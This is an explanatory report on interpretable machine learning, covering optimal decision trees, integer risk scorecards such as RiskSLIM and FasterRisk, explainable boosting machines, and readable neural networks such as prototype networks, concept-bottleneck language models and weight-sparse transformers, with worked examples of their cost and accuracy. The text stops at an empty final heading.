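A small increase in the number of conditions can make a problem impractical. In tests on artificial data, van der Linden and colleagues found that STreeD needed minutes to find the best depth-4 tree for 100,000 rows and 250 conditions, but more than two hours with 300 conditions. For a million rows, it could handle about 150 conditions at that depth.

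The analyst's choice of cut-offs therefore has a large effect. In the comparison of 11 datasets, Tu and Fan divided each numeric variable at every tenth percentile, which gave 159 conditions for a set of home-equity credit records. In their paper on feature reduction, they allowed up to 100 intervals per variable, which gave 758 conditions for the same records. Across the five datasets in that paper, STreeD's median time was 7 seconds at depth 2, 98 seconds at depth 3 and the full ten-minute limit at depth 4. At depths 5 to 7, it returned no tree within the time and memory limits. DL8.5, an older solver, returned trees at those depths but did not prove any of them optimal.

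Tu and Fan address this problem by searching only 20 promising conditions at a time. The first 20 come from a random forest. STreeD finds the best tree built from them, and the method then keeps the conditions in that tree and replaces the rest. At depth 4, the median time was 18 seconds. In 60 of 75 comparisons at depths 2 to 4, training accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the full search. The method cannot prove that its tree is the best over all conditions, but an analyst who only wants a good tree may not need that proof.

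The time-outs also matter less because deeper trees often predict new cases no better than shallower ones. In the same study, test accuracy was highest at depth 3 for two of the five datasets, depth 4 for two, and depth 5 for one. A depth-5 tree can have 32 leaves, which already makes it hard to understand as a whole. Rudin's 2025 statement that researchers can find accurate, sparse trees "within seconds or minutes" is well supported for trees of this size if the data has no more than a few hundred conditions.

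### Whether the best tree predicts better

The best tree on the training data may still do badly on new cases, and researchers have disagreed for years about whether optimal trees are worth the extra effort. In 2017, Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn reported that optimal trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than CART trees. In 2021, Arman Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that CART often did better. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute most of this conflict to the limits each study set on tree size. Bertsimas and Dunn mainly compared trees of the same depth. In the 2021 study, CART trees could grow to depth 30, while GOSDT, an optimal-tree method, had such a high penalty on leaves that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any dataset.

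Van der Linden and colleagues, some of whom developed STreeD, ran a larger comparison on 109 datasets with between 250 and 100,000 rows. They tuned both optimal trees and CART, and measured accuracy on cases left out of training. With the same depth limit, optimal trees were more accurate than CART by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5. Without a depth limit, CART was very slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were about five times as large.

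The main benefit of optimality is therefore a smaller tree, which matters a great deal if someone has to read it. On a dataset of electricity prices with 10,000 training rows, an optimal tree with 8 leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than 100. With more data, CART with no limit on tree size became more accurate than the optimal trees on this and two other large datasets, but its trees had up to tens of thousands of nodes. An organisation that cares only about accuracy has no reason to use such a large tree because, as van der Linden and colleagues note, random forests or neural networks already serve that purpose.

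In 2001 Leo Breiman, one of CART's inventors, gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was grading CART, and that one algorithm's failure to find a good tree does not show that none exists. The results on the 109 datasets support part of this criticism, because CART missed better trees of the same depth. But the gain was only one or two points, which does not by itself show that a small tree can match the best black box.

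Van der Linden and colleagues examined the common argument that optimal trees are more likely to overfit because the search is so thorough. They found that this happens on small datasets if the analyst fixes the depth and does not tune the size. When they tuned the size, optimal trees were less sensitive to noise than greedy ones. The five tuning methods they tried, including limits on depth and penalties on leaves, all gave about the same accuracy.

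Tuning multiplies the computing time, however. Analysts usually compare settings by cross-validation, the repeated training and testing that Angelino and colleagues used to measure the accuracy of their rule lists. Comparing ten settings on five divisions of the data requires 50 searches, which take two and a half minutes in total at 3 seconds each, or more than an hour at 87 seconds each. CART would finish the same work almost immediately. An hour of computing is trivial for a model that will affect thousands of people, but an analyst who has to repeat it after every correction to the data will notice the delay.

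### What theory guarantees

Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, examine how much an analyst loses by having to find the tree from limited data. For trees that predict numbers, they measure excess error, which is the average squared error beyond what noise makes unavoidable. Let E_L be the excess error of the best possible tree with L leaves, which an analyst could identify only with unlimited data. For a dataset with n rows and d variables, one version of their result says that the optimal tree on the training data satisfies

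excess error ≤ 3 × (E_L + c × (L ln(nd) + u) / n)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−u). The constant c depends on the range of the outcome and the amount of noise.

The term L ln(nd) comes from counting trees, as in the Occam's razor bound. Each split uses one of d variables and one of at most n cut-offs, so there are no more than (nd)^L ways to divide the data into L groups, and the logarithm of that is L ln(nd). If the analyst knew in advance which splits to use, the logarithm would disappear and this part of the error would be proportional to L/n. With 10,000 rows and 20 variables, ln(nd) is about 12, so having to search for the splits makes this part of the error about twelve times as large, ignoring constants. It is still small when n is large, and doubling the data nearly halves it.

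People who want a readable tree often choose fewer leaves than would give the best predictions. In that case E_L is most of the error, and multiplying it by 3 makes the guarantee weak. Xu and colleagues also prove a sharper version for this situation:

√(excess error) ≤ √E_L + C × √((L ln(nd) + u) / n)

where C again depends on the range of the outcome and the noise. As the data grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the optimal tree does about as well as the best possible tree of that size. The theorem needs no assumption about how the variables are distributed, and no limit on depth. The researchers prove related results for trees that predict categories.

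The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it does not give a figure for a particular bank or hospital, and it does not compare optimal trees with greedy ones. Its guarantee is also weak when E_L is large, which happens if no small tree describes the data well. Van der Linden and colleagues created data of that kind by making the outcome depend on whether a weighted sum of the variables passed a threshold. A tree can only approximate a weighted sum with many small steps, so CART without a depth limit beat the small optimal trees when there was little noise, though it needed far more leaves. For such data, an analyst who wants a short, accurate model would do better with one that adds up points than with a tree.

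## Training scoring systems and additive models, and the expert time they need

Scoring systems such as the loan scorecard suit data in which several conditions each shift the risk a little. People have built them by hand since at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners points for facts about their lives and used the total to predict whether they would succeed on parole. Many scorecards still come from panels of experts, or from an analyst who rounds the output of ordinary statistical software. An algorithm can search for the best scorecard directly, but the search is hard because the points must be whole numbers.

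### A recidivism card and the problem behind it

In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) used their algorithm RiskSLIM to build the card below from the records of 22,530 prisoners. The card predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of release. Rudin printed the same five rows in 2019.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
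| Any prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for age. That total of 2 corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with six such arrests gets two points for the arrests and loses one for age, which leaves a total of 1 and a risk of 50%.

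To choose the points, RiskSLIM minimises

average of −ln(probability the card gave to what actually happened) + λ × number of conditions on the card

The average is the logistic loss. If the card gives someone a 73.1% risk and police arrest them again, the loss for that person is 0.31. If police don't arrest them again, it is 1.31. A wrong prediction of 95.3% gives a loss of 3.05. The rule-list objective counts every mistake equally, but the logistic loss penalizes confident mistakes more, so training favours cards whose predicted risks match how often people are actually re-arrested.

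In Rudin's version of the problem, each condition can have any whole number of points from −10 to 10. Ten conditions allow 21^10 possible cards, or about 1.7 × 10^13. A computer checking a million cards a second would need more than six months to check them all. The prisoners' records had 48 candidate conditions, which allow about 3 × 10^63 cards.

### How rounding spoils a model

One shortcut is to fit a logistic regression without requiring whole-number weights, then round them. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes half the variables and cuts the largest weight by almost a third. The weights were already distorted before rounding, because the usual way to get a short list of variables is to penalise large weights, which also shrinks the ones that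 remain.

An analyst can keep small weights from rounding to zero by first multiplying all the weights by the same number. If the largest weight becomes 5, the points on the card are 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. But the totals are then about 3.4 times too large, so a person whose risk should be 73% gets a predicted risk of 97%.

Ustun and Rudin compared these shortcuts with RiskSLIM on the prisoners' records, allowing up to five conditions. They used AUROC to measure how well each card ranked people. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the risk on the card and the share of people who were arrested.

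| Method | Conditions left | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the weights | 1 | 0.555 | 7.3% |
| Multiply, then round | 5 | 0.692 | 24.2% |
| Give every condition +1 or −1 | 5 | 0.698 | 21.8% |
| RiskSLIM | 5 | 0.699 | 2.4% |

RiskSLIM would be much more useful to a court than the crude method of single points if judges read the percentages, but would add almost nothing if the court only wanted to rank prisoners. Ustun and Rudin found that refitting the table that converts totals into risks corrected some of the crude method's errors, but could not restore lost variables or fix cards on which people with a higher total had a lower actual risk.

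### How RiskSLIM finds the best card

RiskSLIM uses cutting planes, which work because the logistic loss is shaped like a bowl. A flat plane that touches the bowl at one point lies below it everywhere else, so each plane gives a lower bound on the loss of every possible scoring system.

With a single condition, the bowl is a curve and the planes are straight lines. Suppose 70% of the people who meet the condition were arrested again, and the algorithm must choose a whole number of points from −10 to 10. This example has no size penalty, and the points alone determine the risk. The algorithm starts at 0, where the loss is 0.693 and the line falls by 0.2 for each extra point.

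| Points tried | True loss | Lowest loss the lines still allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | −1.307, at 10 points |
| 10 | 3.000 | 0.493, at 1 point |
| 1 | 0.613 | 0.613, at 1 point |

On each try, the algorithm picks the number of points that looks best according to the lines so far, calculates the true loss there and adds a new line. After the third try, the lines rule out any loss below 0.613, and the algorithm already has a card with that loss, so it has proved that 1 point is best after calculating the loss for 3 of the 21 options. Only those calculations use the data, so with ten times as many rows they take about ten times as long, but the rest of the search changes little.

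With many conditions, finding the lowest whole-number point on the planes becomes a hard problem in itself. On artificial data with 50,000 rows and 20 variables, the standard method got stuck in its 86th round and still had a poor card after six hours. RiskSLIM avoids this by combining the planes with branch and bound, the method behind CORELS:

1. It ignores the whole-number requirement and finds the lowest point on the current planes, which a computer can do quickly.
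2. If a condition gets a fraction, such as 1.4 points, it splits the search into cards with at most 1 point for that condition and cards with at least 2.
3. If every condition gets a whole number, it calculates the true loss and adds a plane there.
4. It discards any branch that cannot contain a better card than the best one so far, and continues until no branches remain.

On the same artificial data, RiskSLIM had found a card within 10% of the best possible objective value after nine minutes and the best card after almost four hours.

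Ustun and Rudin then ran the method for 20 minutes on each of six real datasets, again with up to five conditions. It proved its card optimal on two. On the other four, it showed only that the objective could be improved by at most 3.5% to 27.8%, depending on the dataset. The limit for the recidivism card was 3.9%, so a slightly better card may exist.

### A faster search without the proof

FasterRisk, the method of Liu and colleagues, saves time by not proving that its result is optimal. It first builds a logistic regression with few variables, adding one at a time and keeping the ten best candidates at each stage so that the result doesn't depend on a single choice. It then swaps single variables in and out to collect other models that fit almost as well. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by up to 20 different numbers and rounds the weights one by one, each time choosing the rounding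 that should reduce the fit least.

FasterRisk scales the weights by a multiplier, then divides by the same multiplier when it calculates risks. If the ideal weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, RiskSLIM has to round the 0.5 to 0 or 1. FasterRisk can double all three, print 1, 2 and 3 on the card, and halve the total before converting it into a risk. The reader sees only whole numbers and a table of risks.

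FasterRisk finished in under five minutes on all nine datasets that Liu and colleagues tried. RiskSLIM often failed to finish within 15 minutes. On the Broward County records, which the researchers had turned into 134 yes-or-no conditions, it could not finish any card with more than two conditions. On a set of credit records with 1,917 conditions, it could not finish any card with more than one. Even with an hour, RiskSLIM produced worse cards than FasterRisk in almost every case.

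Part of the reason is that the multiplier lets FasterRisk choose from many more cards. A proof from RiskSLIM covers only cards without a multiplier, so a card that RiskSLIM has proved optimal may still perform worse than one from FasterRisk. A regulator who asked for proof that no good card existed would have to specify the type of card carefully.

### Fitting curves one variable at a time

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) avoids most of this difficulty. It is an additive model with a curve for each variable, and it adds the heights of the curves at a person's values to get the log-odds. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how the training works.

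Suppose a bank has data on borrowers' debts, income and time in their job, and 20% of them defaulted. The EBM starts by predicting 20% for everyone. It then fits a very small decision tree to the errors using debts alone, and uses it to move the debt curve slightly up where borrowers defaulted more than predicted and slightly down where they defaulted less. It does the same for income, using the errors that remain, and then for time in the job. It repeats this cycle, often thousands of times. Because each step is small, a pattern related to both debts and income is split between their two curves instead of being assigned entirely to whichever variable was fitted first.

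Training an EBM requires no combinatorial search because it doesn't involve choosing which variables to leave out, and the curves can have any height. The total effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. Going from 10 variables to 20 doubles the number of small trees in each cycle but squares the number of possible scorecards.

Training an EBM is still slow compared with training ordinary boosted trees, which can use every variable in each tree and usually handle a table of tens of thousands of rows in seconds. An EBM fits a separate tree for each variable, adds terms for some pairs of variables, then repeats this on several subsamples and averages the results. Liyanage and Thayasivam's EBM took 22 seconds on a small set of heart disease records, four minutes on census data about income, and nearly eight minutes on credit card transactions, times that would matter little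 to a bank or a hospital. Better settings cut the census time to 26 seconds with the same AUROC, though finding them took many extra training runs.

An additive model is hard to use by hand once it has been trained. A model with 30 variables has 30 curves to read, and nobody in an emergency ward will add up their heights. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) make this complaint about EBMs in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, and say that even scorecards with points such as +5 and −3 can lead to mistakes under pressure.

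Boosting can also produce a scorecard. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) tested such a method on twelve datasets in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*. Their classification scorecards predicted competitively and had 60% fewer rules on average than those from AutoScore, an existing program for clinical scores. AutoScore is a fairly weak baseline, since Liu and colleagues found that it did very badly on some of their datasets.

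### What the experts have to decide

Faster algorithms reduce computing time, but someone still has to specify what makes a model usable. Ustun and Rudin worked with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital on a scorecard to predict seizures in intensive care patients, using 5,427 recordings of brain activity with 87 variables. An earlier RiskSLIM card had six conditions, one of which could require a doctor to check for several patterns in the recording. The doctors asked for a card with no more than four inputs. They also ruled out any card on which a past seizure lowered the predicted risk, and limited how many cut-offs a doctor would have to check for each pattern.

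These requests became 20 extra constraints. In under 20 minutes, RiskSLIM found the best card that met them all, with an AUROC of 0.80. The best card from the rounding methods reached about 0.75, and each of those methods had to train 33,000 models because most of its cards violated the constraints. An analyst who had tried only rounding might have told the doctors that their requests were too strict.

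The demands did lower the card's AUROC. A logistic regression with 26 variables and no whole-number requirement reached 0.845. A fifth input would have raised the card's AUROC to 0.816, but the hospital team preferred four because doctors would have taken longer to check five. An algorithm could not have made that choice without information about how doctors work. The method in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026), which trains a card for the quality of the decisions it leads to, also depends on human judgment, because somebody first has to say how many needless treatments are worth accepting to catch one more case.

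Good software can also save experts time. Rudin recalls a collaborator who spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the results, before RiskSLIM helped him.

### Manhole fires in New York

Rudin's main evidence that expert time is worthwhile comes from her work on New York City's electrical grid, which she began in 2007. Her team had to predict which of the city's manholes would catch fire or explode. The records included old cable accounts, free-text trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, and results from a new inspection programme. Even the structured tables were hard to combine into one database.

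The team tried the most powerful methods of the time, including boosting and support vector machines, but Rudin wrote in 2025 that none of them improved on logistic regression. A logistic regression has one weight for each variable, which the team could show to the power engineers. If a model had rated newer cables as more dangerous, for example, an engineer might have pointed out that the recorded date was that of the last repair. The engineers' comments helped the team correct the data, drop false assumptions about how the records came about, and redefine what they were trying to predict. Rudin says that these changes improved the predictions significantly.

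The story shows that a readable model can help to find faults in data, in this case with no loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the model had to be readable, because nobody repeated the project with the same engineers using a black box and a post-hoc explanation. Any long conversation with people who knew the cables would probably have revealed some of the faults. The records were also unusually bad, so an organisation with clean data should expect a smaller benefit.

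Rudin adds that many organisations have nobody who can do this work, because universities teach deep learning and not interpretable methods. She cites no survey, so the claim rests on her experience. She also complained in 2019 that standard toolkits gave little help with interpretable models. That problem has eased, since FasterRisk, Georgantas and Richiardi's method and EBMs all have free code, but the code doesn't replace expert knowledge of subjects such as cables or seizures.

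### Letting a language model suggest the rules

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues try to automate some of that knowledge with AgentScore, a system that builds clinical checklists. Most algorithms for scoring systems choose from a fixed list of conditions, so an expert has to think of each useful condition beforehand. AgentScore uses large language models to propose the conditions. Ordinary code alone makes the final selection by testing each proposal on patient data, removing those that add nothing new, and limiting the length of the checklist.

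One of its checklists estimates the risk of death for people with cystic fibrosis. FEV₁ is the amount of air a person can force out in one second, given here as a percentage of the normal amount.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| FEV₁ at least 15% below the patient's best in five years | +1 |
| FEV₁ of 50% or less | +1 |
| FEV₁ of 30% or less | +1 |
| At least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home | +1 |

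Two points mean high risk. A patient with an FEV₁ of 28% meets two conditions and is therefore high risk on that measurement alone. A lung specialist would think to include the comparison with the patient's best result in five years, but the records have no column for it.

On eight prediction tasks, AgentScore did better than existing methods for building scores and about as well as more flexible interpretable models. On two further tasks, with data from outside the training set, it ranked patients better than the scores in established guidelines. These results suggest that a language model can do some of the work of inventing conditions. But the eight tasks used MIMIC-IV and eICU, two databases of hospital records that other researchers had already organised for study, so the results are little evidence that it could do the slower work of the manhole project, where the team had to discover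 that the records were wrong.

### When the extra work pays for itself

Rudin's claim that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model holds if

number of wrong decisions avoided × cost of each one > extra cost of building the model

In this invented example, an interpretable model takes an extra 400 hours of an analyst's time at $100 an hour, plus $10,000 of other experts' time, for a total extra cost of $50,000. The table shows how many wrong decisions the model would have to prevent in its first year to recover that cost.

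| Organisation | Decisions a year | Cost of a wrong decision | Errors to avoid | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 100,000 | $500 | 100 | 0.1% |
| County court, counting harm to everyone | 1,000 | $10,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| County court, counting only its own budget | 1,000 | $250 | 200 | 20% |

Rudin's claim seems to hold for the bank, and for the court if harm to defendants and victims counts. It fails if only the court's own budget counts, because the new model would have to prevent errors in a fifth of all cases to recover its extra cost, and no realistic change of model would do that. If 100 similar courts shared the cost of one model, each would have to avoid only two errors a year. A charity or a state government could therefore justify paying for work that no single court could. AI agents that halved the analyst's hours would cut the extra cost to $30,000 and lower all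 of these break-even thresholds by 40%.

The calculation also assumes that the extra work prevents errors, which is hard for an organisation to check. If the old and new models disagreed about 10% of cases, as in the earlier example of a regulator's test, even the bank would need more than a year of decisions to distinguish a gain of 0.1 percentage points from chance. Managers therefore usually can't get proof of the savings before hiring the analyst.

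## Training neural networks that people can read

Rule lists, trees and scorecards start from columns that already mean something, such as debts or prior arrests. Photographs have no such columns. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers, each giving the strength of one colour at one point. If the camera moves slightly, the number that described a bird's beak now describes the sky. Limiting a model to a few pixels therefore does not make it readable. Words mean more than pixels do, but their meaning depends on the words around them, as when "not bad" is used as praise.

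A neural network turns its inputs into new variables, layer by layer. A developer who wants a readable network therefore has to constrain those internal variables or the connections between them. Highlighting the part of a picture that affected the prediction is not enough, because it shows where the relevant information is but not what the network does with it. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog in which the highlighted evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the evidence for "transverse flute".

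### Comparing parts of a picture

In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Rudin and others published *This Looks Like That*, which introduced a network called ProtoPNet. It classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are parts of training pictures. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), prototype networks often start with a pretrained black box that converts each region of the picture into a list of numbers. The network then measures how closely any region matches each prototype, and the last layer turns the matches into a score for each class.

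| Prototype | Best match in the new picture | Weight for cardinal | Weight for tanager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crest of a cardinal | 0.9 | 3 | 0 |
| Thick orange beak of a cardinal | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Black wing of a scarlet tanager | 0.1 | 0 | 4 |

The cardinal scores 0.9 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.3 and the tanager scores 0.4. A birdwatcher can check this sum much as a borrower can check the loan scorecard.

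ProtoPNet's training adds penalties that pull regions of each picture towards prototypes of the correct class and away from those of other classes. From time to time, the algorithm also replaces each prototype with the closest real region from a training picture, so that people can see what the prototype represents.

This design ties every prototype to a class label, and developers usually have to retrain the whole network. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) avoids both. It leaves a large vision network called DINOv2 unchanged and trains a new layer on top of it. The layer has 1,024 prototypes and can use at most 16 of them in any one picture. It assigns each patch of the picture to exactly one prototype, such as a wheel, and adds a second code for the kind of wheel. A small decoder network then has to reproduce DINOv2's summary of the whole picture from the prototype assignments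 and second codes alone. That summary is the training target, so nobody has to label the pictures.

On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, a simple classifier classified 83.2% of pictures correctly using the reproduced summary and 83.4% using the original. On four collections of similar-looking birds, cars, dogs and flowers, accuracy fell by between 0 and 2.2 percentage points.

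Accuracy drops only slightly, but the prediction is harder to trace than ProtoPNet's simple sum. DINOv2 is still a black box, and the decoder combines the codes in ways nobody could follow by hand. A reader can find out which parts the prediction depended on, but not every step from those parts to the answer.

### Predicting named concepts first

A prototype has no name, so the reader has to decide what it shows. Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, start with the names. For example, a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays might first have to predict whether there are bone spurs and whether the joint space is narrow, then calculate the grade from those predictions alone. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that value and see how the grade changes. Training minimises

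error in the final prediction + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets the importance of getting the concepts right. Somebody therefore has to label the concepts in the training examples, which is a huge task for a language model.

The company Guide Labs automated this labelling for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls the model the first interpretable model that can trace any word it generates to human concepts, the prompt and the training data. According to its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company extracted topic tags from millions of documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and trained a smaller model to label 11 billion passages.

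A language model gives every possible next word a score. In Steerling, a concept layer just before this step splits the score into three parts:

score for a word = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Because the named concepts cannot capture everything, the model also learns about 100,000 unnamed ones during training. The remainder is whatever both kinds miss. The score is a plain sum, so each concept's contribution to it is exact. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time. Training penalizes the model for predicting the wrong concepts, leaving too much in the remainder, or using unnamed concepts to repeat the named ones.

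The concept layer makes up only 4% of Steerling's parameters. To measure its effect on performance, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the layer. It found a small difference in how quickly they improved with more computing, and concluded that the loss in performance does not grow with model size. But the largest of these models used less than a two-hundredth of the computing used to train Steerling, so the loss at Steerling's size is an extrapolation.

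Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Guide Labs estimates that those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power as Steerling. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of using less computing power.

Much of what the layer shows may also be hard to put into words. By Guide Labs' measure, concepts account for about 88% of the scores and the remainder for 12%, but the 88% includes unnamed concepts. The company tried removing the remainder but decided that the model lost too much ability.

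### Setting most weights to zero

Prototypes and concept layers make one stage of a network readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify the whole network. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A weight is the strength of a connection between two units, and a weight of zero means no connection. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

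After each training step, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in each layer's tables and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights and usually reduces the number it keeps over the first half of training.

The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while the rest of the network still did the task well. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

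One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for this has 12 nodes (the points where units read, process or write information) and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. One unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
2. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first unit to find the opening mark. It then copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where the value determines the closing mark.

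Reading a circuit can also reveal when a model will fail. One circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists. The model did make these mistakes, as did ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single connections and found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary networks.

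Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of the same ability. If an ordinary model cost $1 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. One reason is that graphics chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered nonzero weights do not fit into such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion on other work.

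Reading the circuits also takes time. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and still spent about a day on each. The six main channels in the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers thought this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

Gao and colleagues expect better methods to make these networks more efficient, but think they are unlikely ever to match ordinary ones. They suggest training a sparse model to match an ordinary one layer by layer, then studying the sparse model to understand the ordinary one. In an early test, they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. But a sparse model used this way is a kind of post-hoc explanation, so it may be wrong wherever the two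 models differ.

### Readable networks for tables

Networks for tables face more competition, because a short tree or scorecard may already predict well. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, describe XNNTAB, which they train in four steps:

1. They train a small ordinary network.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's last internal layer as 64 features and has a penalty for using many at once.
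3. They retrain the final layer to predict from the rewritten version.
4. They merge the last two layers, so that the prediction depends on a single weighted sum of the 64 features.

A separate program then looks for a short rule that describes the people who strongly activate each feature. The table shows the accuracy of predicting which people in census records have high incomes and which customers in bank records will leave.

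| Model | Incomes | Bank customers |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 86.9% | 86.1% |
| Ordinary network | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| XNNTAB | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| Decision tree | 85.1% | 84.9% |

Making the network readable did not reduce its accuracy, but on the income data a decision tree was just as accurate. An average XNNTAB prediction on that data involved 30 active features, so a reader would have to inspect about 30 rules to understand one prediction.

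The rules do not fully describe the features either. One rule covers unmarried people without a bachelor's degree whose capital gains were $8,028 or less. It describes only 76% of the people who strongly activated its feature, and the rule for another feature describes 24%. The weighted sum of the features is exact, but the rules are post-hoc explanations of those features.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, explain predictions through past cases instead. They start with TabICL, a network pretrained on many tables that can predict on a new table without retraining. They replace its last stage with a weighted average:

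predicted risk = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

For a loan, yᵢ is 1 if past borrower i defaulted and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for borrowers whom the network scores as more similar to the applicant. If five borrowers each get a weight of 0.2 and one of them defaulted, the predicted risk is 20%, and a loan officer can look up all five files.

On 55 datasets, one version of this method was correct 82.87% of the time, compared with 82.91% for a similar network with an opaque last stage. But it spread the weight over the equivalent of 29% of the training rows, which would be 2,900 rows in a set of 10,000. Using only five neighbours made the explanation short enough to read but lowered accuracy to 81.28%, a drop of about 1.6 percentage points.

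The loan officer would still not know why the network considers those five borrowers similar. Miftachov and colleagues examined this question with diabetes records. Their method selected patients who were much closer to the new patient in blood glucose and body mass index, two major risk factors, than those chosen by an ordinary nearest-neighbour method. That is reassuring for diabetes, but somebody would have to repeat the check for each new use.

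### Whether prototypes and concepts mean what they seem to

A reader may think a network has matched two beaks when it has matched their colour or the blurred background. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues found that deliberately added noise, and even the slight distortions of JPEG compression, could make ProtoPNet match parts in ways that made no sense to a person. ProtoPNet still added up its similarity scores correctly in these cases, but its explanation that one part looked like another was false.

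One prototype can also mix several things. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) presents a method that lets users correct this. In a study with 54 people, each participant saw ten of the least consistent prototypes for birds, cars or pets. If a participant thought a prototype mixed different things, they sorted its examples into two groups, and the method split the prototype. This brings the network's prototypes closer to what its users see, although users may disagree about where to split them.

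Pardyl and colleagues measured consistency by taking a part in one picture and searching other pictures for the same part. On bird photographs, the top result was correct up to 5.9 percentage points more often with their method than with other methods trained without labels. This improvement does not establish that every prototype has a single meaning.

Named concepts have a similar weakness, called leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. This is possible because a concept's value can be any number between 0 and 1. The network might use 0.71 for one gender and 0.74 for another, but a reader would see only "sports" in both cases.

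A common remedy for leakage is to give the later layers the true concept labels during training instead of the predicted values, which can carry extra information. Guide Labs always did this at the start of Steerling's training and later did it half the time. In the final stage it reduced the share to zero, because true labels are not available when people use the model. Leakage could therefore have occurred in that stage.

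Guide Labs also tested whether its concept names made sense. Raters saw the words most typical of each concept's passages and scored possible names from 1 to 5. The machine-written names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. These scores support the names as labels for the training text, but do not show that the model's internal values have the same meaning. To test that, Guide Labs had an AI judge compare each name with the words that the concept made the model most likely to produce. The judge's average score was 3.77.

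A pseudonymous forum user objected, in a post also titled *Steerling-8B*, that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts did not affect its decisions. Every concept's contribution goes into the score, which answers part of this objection. A harder test is to strengthen a concept and see whether the text changes. When Guide Labs first tried this, about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to such changes, and the average rating for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. The concepts influence the text, but they may still carry more information than their names suggest.

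The units in sparse transformers have no fixed labels, so researchers have to work out what each one does and test their interpretation. Gao and colleagues found that removing a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the corresponding task, which is good evidence that the model needs that circuit. But some units in the more complex circuits had several functions, and the researchers acknowledge that their circuits would not pass the strictest tests of whether an interpretation is complete.

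### The gap between readable and leading models

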